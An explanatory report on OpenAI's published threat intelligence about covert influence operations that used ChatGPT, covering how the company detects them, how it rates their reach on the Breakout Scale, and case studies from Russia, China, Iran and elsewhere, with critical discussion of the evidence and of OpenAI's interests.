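# OpenAI's threat intelligence reports on AI in influence operations

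## How OpenAI finds influence operations and rates their reach

Since May 2024, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has published reports on covert influence operations that used its AI models. These operations are deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them and what they intend. The operators may work for a state or for a commercial firm with paying clients. They might run a cluster of fake social media accounts or a website that poses as a local newspaper. OpenAI's investigators describe what the operators asked the model to do, where the results appeared and how real people responded.

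OpenAI's first report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), covered five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. Its only named author is Ben Nimmo, now principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team. Nimmo was previously director of investigations at Graphika, a network analysis firm, and while there he taught part of FutureLearn's online course *Measuring Impact of Disinformation Campaigns*. He also devised the Breakout Scale, the six-category scale that OpenAI has used since the first report to rate how far an operation has spread. The news site CyberScoop listed seven authors for the October 2025 report, with Nimmo first, while *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) credits only the company.

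### From a lead to a ban

OpenAI's investigators work from the company's own logs, which they can do because ChatGPT runs on closed models. People can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can log use, refuse requests and ban accounts. An open-weight model's trained parameters can be downloaded by anyone and run on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor use. If an operator switches to someone else's model, OpenAI's logs do not record what the operator does with it.

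*Influence and cyber operations* (2024) labels OpenAI's cases by where the lead came from, and many of the leads came from outside the company. OpenAI began investigating Stop News, a Russian operation that ran fake news sites aimed at West Africa and Britain, using technical details from a Meta threat report. After Microsoft exposed a set of Iranian websites, OpenAI found the ChatGPT accounts of an operation known as STORM-2035. Outside tips also led it to several hacking groups. OpenAI found A2Z, a network that praised the government of Azerbaijan, on its own.

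Next, the investigators work out which accounts belong together from the language of the prompts, the hours at which the accounts are active and the infrastructure behind them. In the Russian case of August 2026, OpenAI found people who wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. They connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia. Investigators can also sort the accounts within an operation into teams. They split the users behind Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation, into four clusters with different working habits. One cluster reached the models through a service that helps people in Russia get round the country restriction.

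This kind of evidence is more useful for locating operators than for identifying who pays them. OpenAI wrote that the August 2026 accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, but that it could not determine how the operators were related to some real people in Israel who seemed to represent the same institute. For the Chinese operation Spamouflage, it cited Meta and the FBI, which had already tied the activity to Chinese law enforcement.

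The investigators then search the internet for the text the model produced. When a comment on Telegram matches one that ChatGPT wrote for a suspect account, they can link that account's user to the public persona that posted the comment. For A2Z, they found around 150 matching accounts on X and Facebook. The technique can also rule out a suspected case. In June 2024, a viral post on X appeared to expose a Russian troll whose ChatGPT credit had run out. OpenAI established that its models had not produced the message, which contained invalid code and got the model's name wrong.

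Matching logs to public posts is the strongest part of the method, but outsiders cannot fully check it because they can see only the posts. Matching also misses some material. OpenAI conceded in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), the statement that accompanied its first report, that it does not always know how people distribute what its models generate. In the Stop News case, it could not confirm whether some comments had appeared on Facebook and Instagram, because Meta had already taken the accounts down.

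Once they have the posts, the investigators look for authentic engagement, meaning likes, replies, shares and follows from real people outside the operation. Raw figures can mislead. Typical Doppelganger posts on X had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, so OpenAI took the shares to be fake. Views are also hard to interpret. OpenAI (2025) returned to Stop News a year after first exposing it and found some 255,000 views on a YouTube channel of 50 videos, but no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that news media had cited them. Meta and X had disabled many accounts of the Israeli operation before OpenAI added up its engagement, so those figures may be incomplete.

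The investigators score the operation on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI bans the accounts and shares what it calls threat indicators, such as the domain names of an operation's websites, with other companies and sometimes with the authorities. It also publishes some of these indicators for independent researchers, indexed by the Online Operations Kill Chain, a Carnegie Endowment scheme that divides an operation into phases. The company uses its own models to translate, sort and summarise the logs. In October 2024 it reported that this had cut some steps from days to minutes, though the work still needed human judgement throughout.

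### The view from the middle

In October 2024, OpenAI argued that operators most often use its models at an intermediate stage, after they have internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before they publish finished posts or articles. Email and internet service providers are upstream of this stage, and social platforms are downstream. An AI company sees the drafting in between, including instructions that never appear in public, such as a request for a fictitious person's biography. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) added hosting firms and software developers to the upstream side and argued that the company's findings are most useful when it shares them both upstream and downstream.

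Microsoft had identified the websites used by the influence operation STORM-2035. OpenAI found that the people behind them were also writing posts for X and Instagram, and told other companies. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland, which nobody had publicly connected to STORM-2035 before.

Operators also use the models in other ways. A2Z used them at nearly every step, from inventing personas to analysing other people's posts and proofreading the replies. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 mainly had ChatGPT write internal reports to a superior, and OpenAI did not see them use its models for most of the campaign's content. Such reports can reveal more about an operation's organisation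 than drafts do, but operators have a reason to boast in them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different AI models for different parts of the job.

### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo published the scale in 2020 with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. According to *The Breakout Scale*, researchers who expose an operation usually lack reliable information on what it was trying to achieve, so they have trouble measuring its impact. Nimmo proposed rating operations on evidence that is visible as soon as a post goes up and that other researchers can verify. The scale tracks breakout, the point at which content spreads to people outside the community or platform where the operators planted it.

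| Category | Test |
|---|---|
| 1 | The content spreads within one community on one platform |
| 2 | It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform |
| 3 | It spreads across several social media platforms and reaches several communities |
| 4 | It leaves social media altogether and mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it |
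| 6 | It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

Under this wording, a call for violence puts an operation in Category 6 even if few people have read it. The other categories depend on how far the content spreads. For example, posts about the Russian troll hoax spread from X to LinkedIn and Reddit, and journalists sent inquiries. OpenAI rated the hoax at the upper end of Category 3, and would have rated it close to Category 4 if mainstream media had amplified it.

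People acting for the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), an Iranian entity that researchers have studied since 2018, used OpenAI's models to write and proofread articles in English and French, which then appeared on the IUVM website. Investigators also found accounts under its name on TikTok and on two Russian social networks, VKontakte and Odnoklassniki. On 23 May 2024 those accounts had 10, 76 and 274 followers. OpenAI saw no breakout on any of them. IUVM scored 2 because it used several platforms, a website and three social networks. Bad Grammar, a Russian operation that posted comments only on Telegram, scored 1. The scores differ because IUVM used more platforms, and they don't show which operation had more readers.

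The same holds higher on the scale. The Russian campaign of August 2026 had Telegram channels with roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but its other posts drew few views, and OpenAI placed it at the lower end of Category 3. OpenAI had also put Stop News in Category 3 in October 2024, although most of its accounts on X had double-digit follower counts. It did so largely because a church in Yorkshire, a school in Wales and other local bodies had announced "information partnerships" with Stop News websites. A few real institutions in different places raised the rating more than a large but closed following would have.

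### What the scale leaves out

Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) explained that the scale lets analysts rate impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people an operation targets. Skipping that measurement makes the scale quick to use, but it is also the scale's largest gap. A false story that newspapers repeat and readers disbelieve will rank above one that persuades everybody in a small forum. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) treats whether such campaigns shift public opinion at all as an open question, and Breakout scores can't answer it. Nimmo has himself treated engagement figures as a flawed stand-in for impact. In the FutureLearn course, he recommended asking where a story is spreading and who is picking it up.

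Private messages are largely invisible to a scale built on public posts. The Bad Grammar operators used ChatGPT for what looked like private chats, and OpenAI knew of them only through its logs. (The other party was apparently a cryptocurrency scammer.)

Some operations don't need a wide audience. Spamouflage's operators used OpenAI's models to debug code for a website that published personal information about Chinese people abroad who criticised their government, and called them traitors. Such a site can frighten the people it names even if hardly anyone else visits. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues more generally that the scale suits operations that need to go viral to achieve their goals, but has proved less useful for others.

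OpenAI sometimes argues that an operation with a low score still matters. In 2026, it gave a Category 1 to posts on X falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had leaked, but argued that the operation should raise concerns because it targeted a company in a strategically important industry. That company was OpenAI, which had an interest in saying so. OpenAI made a stronger argument in August 2026, when it said the Russian campaign mattered less for the audience it had reached than for the fake institute it had built, which the operators could have gone on to use at a larger scale.

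### The reports and their totals

OpenAI dates its threat reporting from February 2024, when it wrote about hackers with links to governments. Its main publications on influence operations since then are these:

- 30 May 2024: *AI and Covert Influence Operations*, on the first five operations.
- August 2024: a short notice on STORM-2035.
- 9 October 2024: *Influence and cyber operations*, announced in OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024).
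- February 2025: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*.
- June 2025: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).
- October 2025: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a new report under the June title.
- 25 February 2026: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), with four influence operations alongside romance scams and other fraud.
- 10 June 2026: OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), on two clusters of accounts, likely from China.
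- 25 August 2026: *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*.
- 8 October 2026: OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on a Russian and an Iranian operation that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank, and the first to include a Category 5.

The totals in these reports are easy to misread because they count different things. In October 2024 OpenAI reported "more than 20" operations and deceptive networks since the start of that year, including hacking groups. The "over 40" of October 2025 again covered all sorts of abuse. According to the public radio station WEKU (2025), the June 2025 report put influence operations next to a spam business in the Philippines, a recruitment scam with links to Cambodia and a fake employment scheme that resembled North Korean ones. Bot Mutiny's figure of 30, from October 2026, counts only covert influence operations,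 so the drop from over 40 reflects a narrower count rather than a real decline. The 30 also includes only operations OpenAI has chosen to expose. The company called its October 2024 case studies a sample, and it has not said how many other influence operations it banned without writing about them.

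## Social media posts traced to ChatGPT: little response from real people

OpenAI found almost no authentic engagement with any of the five operations it exposed in May 2024. One scored 1 on the Breakout Scale and the other four scored 2. The operators had used the company's models to write more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have written without them. OpenAI warned readers not to confuse this output with impact, because there was no sign that the extra text had attracted more interest from real people.

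| Operation | Origin | Main uses of the models | Where the content appeared | Response | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Russia | Short comments in Russian and English; debugging code | Telegram | Very few likes or replies | 1 |
| Doppelganger | Russia | Comments in five languages; translating and editing articles | 9GAG, X, Facebook, websites | Mostly downvotes on 9GAG; apparently fake shares on X | 2 |
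| Spamouflage | China | Comments and articles, mainly in Chinese; research; debugging code | X, Medium, Blogspot, other sites | Few engagements or follows from real people | 2 |
| IUVM | Iran | Articles in English and French; headlines; website tags | Its own website | No more than 274 followers on any social media account | 2 |
| Zero Zeno | Israel | Comments, articles and invented personas | X, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube, websites | Little beyond its own fake accounts | 2 |

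### The first five operations

The Russian operators of Bad Grammar used OpenAI's models to debug code that apparently automated posting on Telegram. They then generated replies to specific Telegram posts and published them through at least a dozen accounts. They posted some replies as invented Americans on the left and the right, and sometimes two of these personas took opposite sides under the same post. One of the three channels they replied to most often was presented as a conservative American veteran's, but Meta had traced it to Iran. The operators' comments were usually a minority of the replies to a post.

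Doppelganger used four clusters of ChatGPT accounts. One wrote comments for X and 9GAG, a meme-sharing site. Another translated Russian articles into English and French, a third wrote and corrected articles in French, and the fourth turned articles from a German-language website into Facebook posts. The operation reached some real people, but they disliked what they saw. On 9GAG, typical posts drew 5 to 10 upvotes, mainly from the operation's own accounts, and 15 to 200 downvotes. A few fake accounts would reply "hahaha" or "lol", and other users often called them bots. On X, the shares of its posts were apparently fake, and OpenAI found one post with three replies, all calling it a fake.

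Spamouflage's accounts mostly interacted with each other. In April 2024, one of its accounts on X criticised Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident, and received ten replies. The operators had generated the post and all the replies with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI saw no real accounts join in. Some of the operation's other posts apparently had no viewers except OpenAI's investigators.

STOIC, an Israeli firm that manages political campaigns, ran Zero Zeno. OpenAI named the operation after Zeno, the founder of Stoic philosophy, and after the operation's lack of engagement. It posted about the Gaza war, Qatari investment in America and an Israeli trade union organisation, to audiences in Canada, the United States and Israel. A YouTube channel for its Canadian campaign had one video, which had no views as of 25 April 2024. The operators also replied to prominent people with little regard for the subject,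 posting a complaint that Qatar was "buying up" America beneath a post about Donald Trump's taste in music.

Several operators gave themselves away. Bad Grammar's operators posted messages in which the model refused a request, revealing that they were using AI. IUVM's website published article tags that included the model's reply to the operator. Doppelganger's operators attached a comment about Ukraine to a video about Gaza and posted both in a 9GAG channel about motor vehicles, where they received 11 upvotes and 93 downvotes. Zero Zeno gave several accounts the same computer-generated face, and two or more of those accounts sometimes replied to the same post. Better writing could not prevent these mistakes, because the operators made them after the model had generated the text.

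### Elections and a hoax

People in about 50 countries were due to vote in 2024, and many observers feared that AI would flood their elections with propaganda. By October, OpenAI had found four networks that used its models to produce at least some election content. STORM-2035 wrote about the American presidential race, and a Rwandan network wrote about Rwanda's election. Zero Zeno and A2Z touched on elections in India and the European Union. OpenAI put all four networks in Category 2. OpenAI had cut off Zero Zeno's Indian campaign less than a day after it began.

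The Rwandan network was the only one of the four that dealt exclusively with an election. Its operators generated praise for the governing Rwandan Patriotic Front, and some of the accounts posting it published hundreds of tweets an hour. None of the posts that OpenAI identified received more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, but the network's hashtags sometimes reached the top ten on X in Rwanda. The party's official account, with over 300,000 followers, was also using one of those hashtags, so OpenAI could not tell how much the generated tweets had contributed. OpenAI rated the network "potentially" Category 2.

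STORM-2035 published articles of 700 to 900 words on websites that posed as either progressive or conservative. OpenAI found no indication that people had shared the articles on social media, and rated the operation at the low end of Category 2. After Microsoft exposed the operation, one of its users asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that the exposure proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI did not find that article online. OpenAI rated Corrupt Comment, an operation that attacked associates of the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, as Category 1. Most of its accounts on X had no followers.

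The false story about a Russian troll whose ChatGPT credit had run out spread more widely than any of these operations. According to one screenshot, the original post had only five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times as widely. The person behind it, probably in the United States, had earlier used OpenAI's models to start arguments about subjects such as motorcycles and whether the world is flat, but had apparently written the viral message by hand. OpenAI suggested that the hoax appealed to people who already believed Russian trolls could be laughably inept.

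Stop News was the only actual influence operation in the October 2024 report to score above 2. Its Category 3 rating was based on local partnerships, but VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign digital interference, and other researchers concluded that these were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the organisations' websites to add the partnership announcements without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the score to 2 in October 2025.

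### Faked audiences

The scores stayed low in most of the later social media cases, with a few exceptions.

| Report | Operation | Likely origin | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Empowering Ghana | A firm with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates | 2 |
| February 2025 | Accounts linked to IUVM and STORM-2035 | Iran | Low 2 |
| February 2025 | Sponsored Discontent | China | 4, for articles in real media |
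| June 2025 | Sneer Review | China | Low 3, if the engagement was real |
| June 2025 | High Five | Philippines | 2 |
| June 2025 | VAGue Focus | China | Low 2 |
| June 2025 | Helgoland Bite | Russia | Upper 2 |
| June 2025 | Uncle Spam | China | 2 |
| June 2025 | STORM-2035, after its return | Iran | 1 |
| October 2025 | Nine—emdash Line | China | 2 |
| February 2026 | Trolling Stone | Several countries | Low 4, for articles in real media |
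| February 2026 | No Bell | Russia | Low 4, for articles in real media |
| February 2026 | Fish Food | Russia | Top of 3 |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | China | 1 |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon | China | No separate score |

By comparing public figures with its logs, OpenAI found that some of these operations were less popular than they looked. In late 2024 a self-styled youth organisation called Empowering Ghana supported Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia for president. Many of its Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments, all in favour of Bawumia. The operators regularly generated comments in sets of 30, and OpenAI sometimes found a whole set beneath one post, which left perhaps two comments from real people, or none. The Instagram account had around 900,000 followers, but 54% of them also followed the same unrelated account about Australian legislation, and OpenAI judged that the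 operators had probably inflated the follower count. On X, Empowering Ghana had 1,535 followers.

The same comparison cast doubt on Sneer Review, the one social media operation of 2025 to reach Category 3. Its operators spread a false video about Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in the province of Balochistan. TikTok displayed 199 comments on the video, and OpenAI had seen the operators generate 220. The operation's two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes in total, and its main account on X typically got around 10,000 views per tweet. OpenAI could not establish how many of those likes and views were real, so it made the score provisional and said it would lower the score if more evidence of fakery emerged.

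High Five, run by a marketing company in the Philippines, praised President Ferdinand Marcos through five TikTok channels with 6,000 to 12,000 followers each. The channels' videos each got from under 100 to over a million views. The company also tried to fill the comment sections of Filipino news outlets on Facebook. It generated several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments under one report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN.

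VAGue Focus's operators, probably in China, posed as journalists and consultants in Europe and Turkey. Their supposed news outlet had 17,000 followers on X, but its account had been created in 2014 under another name, tweeted for three days and then stayed silent until mid-2024. OpenAI noted that hijacked accounts often have such a history. OpenAI's low score for the operation covered only its public posts. The operators also described the outlet as a cover for gathering intelligence, and they translated offers of $2,000 an hour for interviews about American policy. One well-informed person who accepted could have been more useful to them than the outlet's entire following, but OpenAI lacked the evidence to say whether anyone had.

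The other cases of 2025 showed less apparent engagement. Helgoland Bite supported the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland from an X account with over 27,000 followers, but its Telegram channel had only 1,755 subscribers. Uncle Spam argued both for and against American tariffs, and most of its posts on X received few or no likes. STORM-2035 returned with tweets that typically drew 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. Its operators were now posting only on X, so the operation's score fell from 2 to 1.

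Nine—emdash Line took its name from China's territorial claim in the South China Sea and from the dashes in its generated posts. Often the only replies to these posts came from other accounts in the network. In one case an operator attacked Hong Kong democracy activists and then generated a reply in their defence. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts, but some of the network's X accounts stayed active, and the Philippine news site Philstar.com discovered them independently.

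### Is distribution the bottleneck?

Since its first report, OpenAI has argued that operators lack a way to get their content seen. A generated comment still has to compete with everything that real users post. The best evidence came in February 2026 from Fish Food, an operation linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers.

A Fish Food operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. Because the same model had written both tweets for the same operator, OpenAI concluded that each account's following probably mattered more than the AI origin of the text.

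This is close to a natural experiment, though a very small one. The larger account had roughly 700 times as many followers and its tweet had roughly 2,600 times as many views, so follower numbers alone may not explain all of the difference in views. The wording of the tweets also varied, and X's recommendations or fake views could have affected the counts. More importantly, all six tweets came from ChatGPT, so comparing the accounts cannot show whether human writers would have done better or worse.

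Two other operations in the same report did no better on social media than earlier ones. Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and No Bell praised Russia's role in Africa. Both reached the low end of Category 4 because real news sites published some of their articles. But Trolling Stone's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and the largest No Bell page that OpenAI described had about 3,000.

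These findings do not measure what AI adds to an influence operation. Spamouflage has been publicly known since 2019, and researchers had seldom found it reaching real audiences before it began using ChatGPT. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that AI-generated content did not appear to have changed that. This is a fair description of Spamouflage, but it is a poor test of the technology because better posts will make little difference to engagement if almost nobody sees them. The same improvement might matter a good deal to an operator who already has an audience.

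A more useful test would compare human-written and AI-written posts from the same accounts over the same period. Spamouflage's accounts on X and Medium could provide some of the data, since they mixed generated posts with others that appeared to be written manually, often in unidiomatic English. OpenAI reported this mixture but did not compare how the two kinds of posts performed.

Engagement figures also don't measure the labor that operators saved. OpenAI acknowledged that an operation on the scale of A2Z would probably have needed a large team before AI. An operator who gets the same poor results with fewer staff can spend the savings on more attempts or on a better way to reach people. And some campaigns had little time to find an audience. OpenAI described Sneer Review as being in its infancy when the company intervened.

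OpenAI also has an interest in finding that its services had little effect, because it sells them. In the subtitle of its May 2024 announcement, it claimed "no significant audience increase due to our services". Outsiders can check the low view counts of posts that are still online, but they can't as easily check whether OpenAI's services affected those counts.

### The data centre campaign

OpenAI's commercial interests became more conspicuous in June 2026, when it reported on attempts to influence the American debate about AI. The operators of one campaign, Data Center Bandwagon, probably worked for a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans on X and posted comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Some of these drew on a regional newspaper's reporting about the prices a power grid operator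 pays to secure future supply, and they also linked to real news stories. The other operation in the report, Tech and Tariffs, produced cartoons about American trade policy. Its operators specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but not the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

OpenAI needs data centres to train and run its models, so local opposition to them threatens its business. Others with money in the industry were already blaming China. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) had reported five days earlier that Kevin O'Leary, an investor backing a planned 40,000-acre data centre campus in Utah, accused China of spreading misinformation and stirring up opposition. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* counted OpenAI's report among a growing number of such claims from investors and right-wing officials. The experts WIRED interviewed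 doubted that China was funding the protests, and thought any foreign interference was probably adding to existing tensions. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to fuel the accusations.

OpenAI's own evidence gives those accusations little support. The company described the debate as legitimate and wrote that the operators were exploiting concerns the public already had. It found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity and did not claim that the posts had shifted public opinion. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) called these findings limited and judged the remaining evidence for a coordinated Chinese campaign thin. OpenAI could have exaggerated the threat by overstating the posts' reach, but it reported that reach as negligible.

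The conflict of interest is more likely to have affected how much prominence the case received. A year earlier, OpenAI had covered Uncle Spam, another Chinese operation that posted about American tariffs to little response, as one of ten cases in a general report. It gave Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs a report to themselves, in which it called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership". That report brought national news coverage to two operations with hardly any audience, and gave supporters of data centres a Chinese campaign to cite.

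## False fronts and planted articles: the operations that reached real media

Operators who can't attract their own audience can try to reach someone else's. They can pay a news site to run an article, or pitch it to an editor under an invented name. They can also set up a false front, an invented organisation or journalist that hides the real source of a message. OpenAI has given its highest scores to operations that got their material into real news media in ways like these.

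### Sponsored articles in Latin America

In February 2025 OpenAI described an operation, probably run from China, that it called Sponsored Discontent. The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese, mostly during mainland Chinese business hours. They generated short comments attacking Cai Xia, the dissident whom Spamouflage had also targeted, and posted them from X accounts posing as Americans or Indians. The comments drew little response. The operators also had the model translate and expand published Chinese-language articles into long Spanish ones about American failings, on subjects such as homelessness, fentanyl and tariffs.

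News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador ran the Spanish-language articles, often on the day the operators generated them. OpenAI listed 19 by headline, 14 of which appeared in four Peruvian publications. Almost all the sites credited the same person, and some identified that person as the legal representative of what OpenAI believed to be a Chinese company.

The operators had probably paid for at least some of this space. The Peruvian site Wapa labelled one article *patrocinado* ("sponsored"), and the operators had ChatGPT translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. OpenAI put the operation in Category 4, the level for content that mainstream media amplify, because the sites had a wide readership, but it could not establish how many people had read the articles. If the operators did pay, the rating reflects their budget more than how persuasive the articles were.

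### An institute built from other people's work

The Russian campaign of August 2026 had a more elaborate front, but OpenAI did not report that the campaign had placed anything in mainstream media. The operators promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. They had ChatGPT write social media posts that linked to the institute's articles. They also had it write replies to real users of the newsletter platform Substack, typically asking them to follow the institute. One operator generated German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey.

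The institute's articles did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration, came from the Migration Policy Institute but carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The website also had a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia, and some of its text looked machine-translated. One article called Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light.

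Outsiders could check much of this because the website stayed online. In *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that one of the listed experts, Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University, denied any association with the institute. Others on the list had died before the institute was founded. After OpenAI published its findings, someone replaced the food scientist's name on the migration article with the name of one of the real authors. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt reported that the list also included at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram and found that the operators had tried to place papers by fictitious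 authors on real academic platforms.

The institute rejected the accusations, arguing that other people's use of its publications or index did not prove coordination or a shared purpose. That is a fair point about the promotional posts, but Brandt noted that UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, had denied being the institute's partner, and that the institute had not addressed this.

The Telegram channels' followers were the main sign that the campaign had a real audience. Its rating, at the low end of Category 3, was below that of Sponsored Discontent, whose operators had built far less but got their articles printed in newspapers.

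### Dark Clark

The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026 ran a front with real employees, the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, was invented, and OpenAI named the operation Dark Clark after her. The operators posed as her to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work, as Lautman explained in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026). OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many with original research.

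OpenAI inferred that the Russians ran the centre, rather than watching it or working for it, because they had used ChatGPT to write reports on its wage scales and on hiring and firing. OpenAI called the centre the most complex front it had disrupted (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The staff in Latin America apparently did not know who they were working for, and OpenAI said they had done their research "in good faith" (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

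The operators also spread fakes, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. In Ecuador they circulated audio in which the Ukrainian consul seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In March the outlet Lupa Media reported on a TikTok video that falsely accused the Ecuadorian government of using shell companies to recruit its citizens to fight for Ukraine. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The government denied the claim.

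The operators used ChatGPT for some of the fakes, creating fake leaked documents and writing scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reported that some of this material circulated online. But fakes made up a minority of the operators' AI use, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, because of a hoax in Peru. By their own account, the operators emailed schools in May 2026 from an address that appeared to belong to Lima's education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera for seeking independence, but his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators told their superiors that some schools had complied and sent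 photographs. Articles then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. After one of them, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who said they supported Bandera.

NPR reported that this public response from a political figure was the reason for the score. It fits Category 5 on the scale, which requires amplification by high-profile people. One such person is enough, though, and the score doesn't measure how many others saw the story. The research centre, the most elaborate part of the operation, did not contribute to the score, and a forged email spread further than the 60 articles.

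### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation in the same report used seven invented journalists. The operators, who prompted mainly in Persian, had ChatGPT polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and draft pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles that about a dozen small and medium outlets had published or syndicated under the seven names. The earliest dated from July 2025, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reported that more followed after the two countries went to war in 2026. The activity looked to OpenAI like the work of a firm for hire, but OpenAI could not identify the firm.

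Some of these articles faced stricter screening than others. Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC News count cited by NPR. The site has since taken down the author pages. Another of the seven posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and publish posts before staff review them.

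The operators also used ChatGPT to generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI scored the two activities separately, giving the articles a 4 and the comments a 2. The articles scored higher because of where they appeared, but they did not necessarily find many readers. One of the outlets had nearly two million followers on Facebook, yet Johnson noted that the articles often drew few comments or social media reactions.

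### What the operators told their superiors

In both October cases the operators drafted internal reports in ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI evidence it seldom gets from public posts. OpenAI had used such documents before. KPBS (2025) reported that the Chinese operators of Sneer Review had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how they set up and ran the operation, and that their behaviour on social media closely matched the description. Chinese operators' reports on "cyber special operations" are a later example. Internal documents are probably more reliable about procedures than about results. A manager would notice if an employee misdescribed the office routine, but a manager in Russia would have trouble finding out what had happened in a school in Lima.

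OpenAI therefore looked for outside evidence of the successes that Dark Clark's operators claimed. It found articles in the Peruvian and Polish press that matched the operators' account of the school hoax, and the Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event had taken place. OpenAI also cited fact-checks and official denials that appeared to respond to the fake recordings and videos. A denial is good evidence that a government noticed a fake, but it doesn't show how many people believed it.

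In the Peruvian case, press reports confirm that an event took place, but the claims that several schools obeyed the email and sent photographs come from the operators. An operator could have read about a school event and claimed credit for it afterwards. OpenAI knew that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and it warned, in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". It nonetheless described the Bandera affair as a "Russian fake", and the Category 5 rating depends on that judgement. OpenAI has had to lower a score before, in the Stop News case.

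Other claims are harder to interpret. The operators took credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. According to Lautman, both had previously been linked to Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The operators may have belonged to Politology and been reporting their own work, or they may have been padding their reports with someone else's. They asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation, which fits either explanation.

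OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both. In July 2026 the research group All Eyes on Wagner had found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions that Politology had paid for, but did not establish a link between those accounts and Dark Clark.

### Did AI make the difference?

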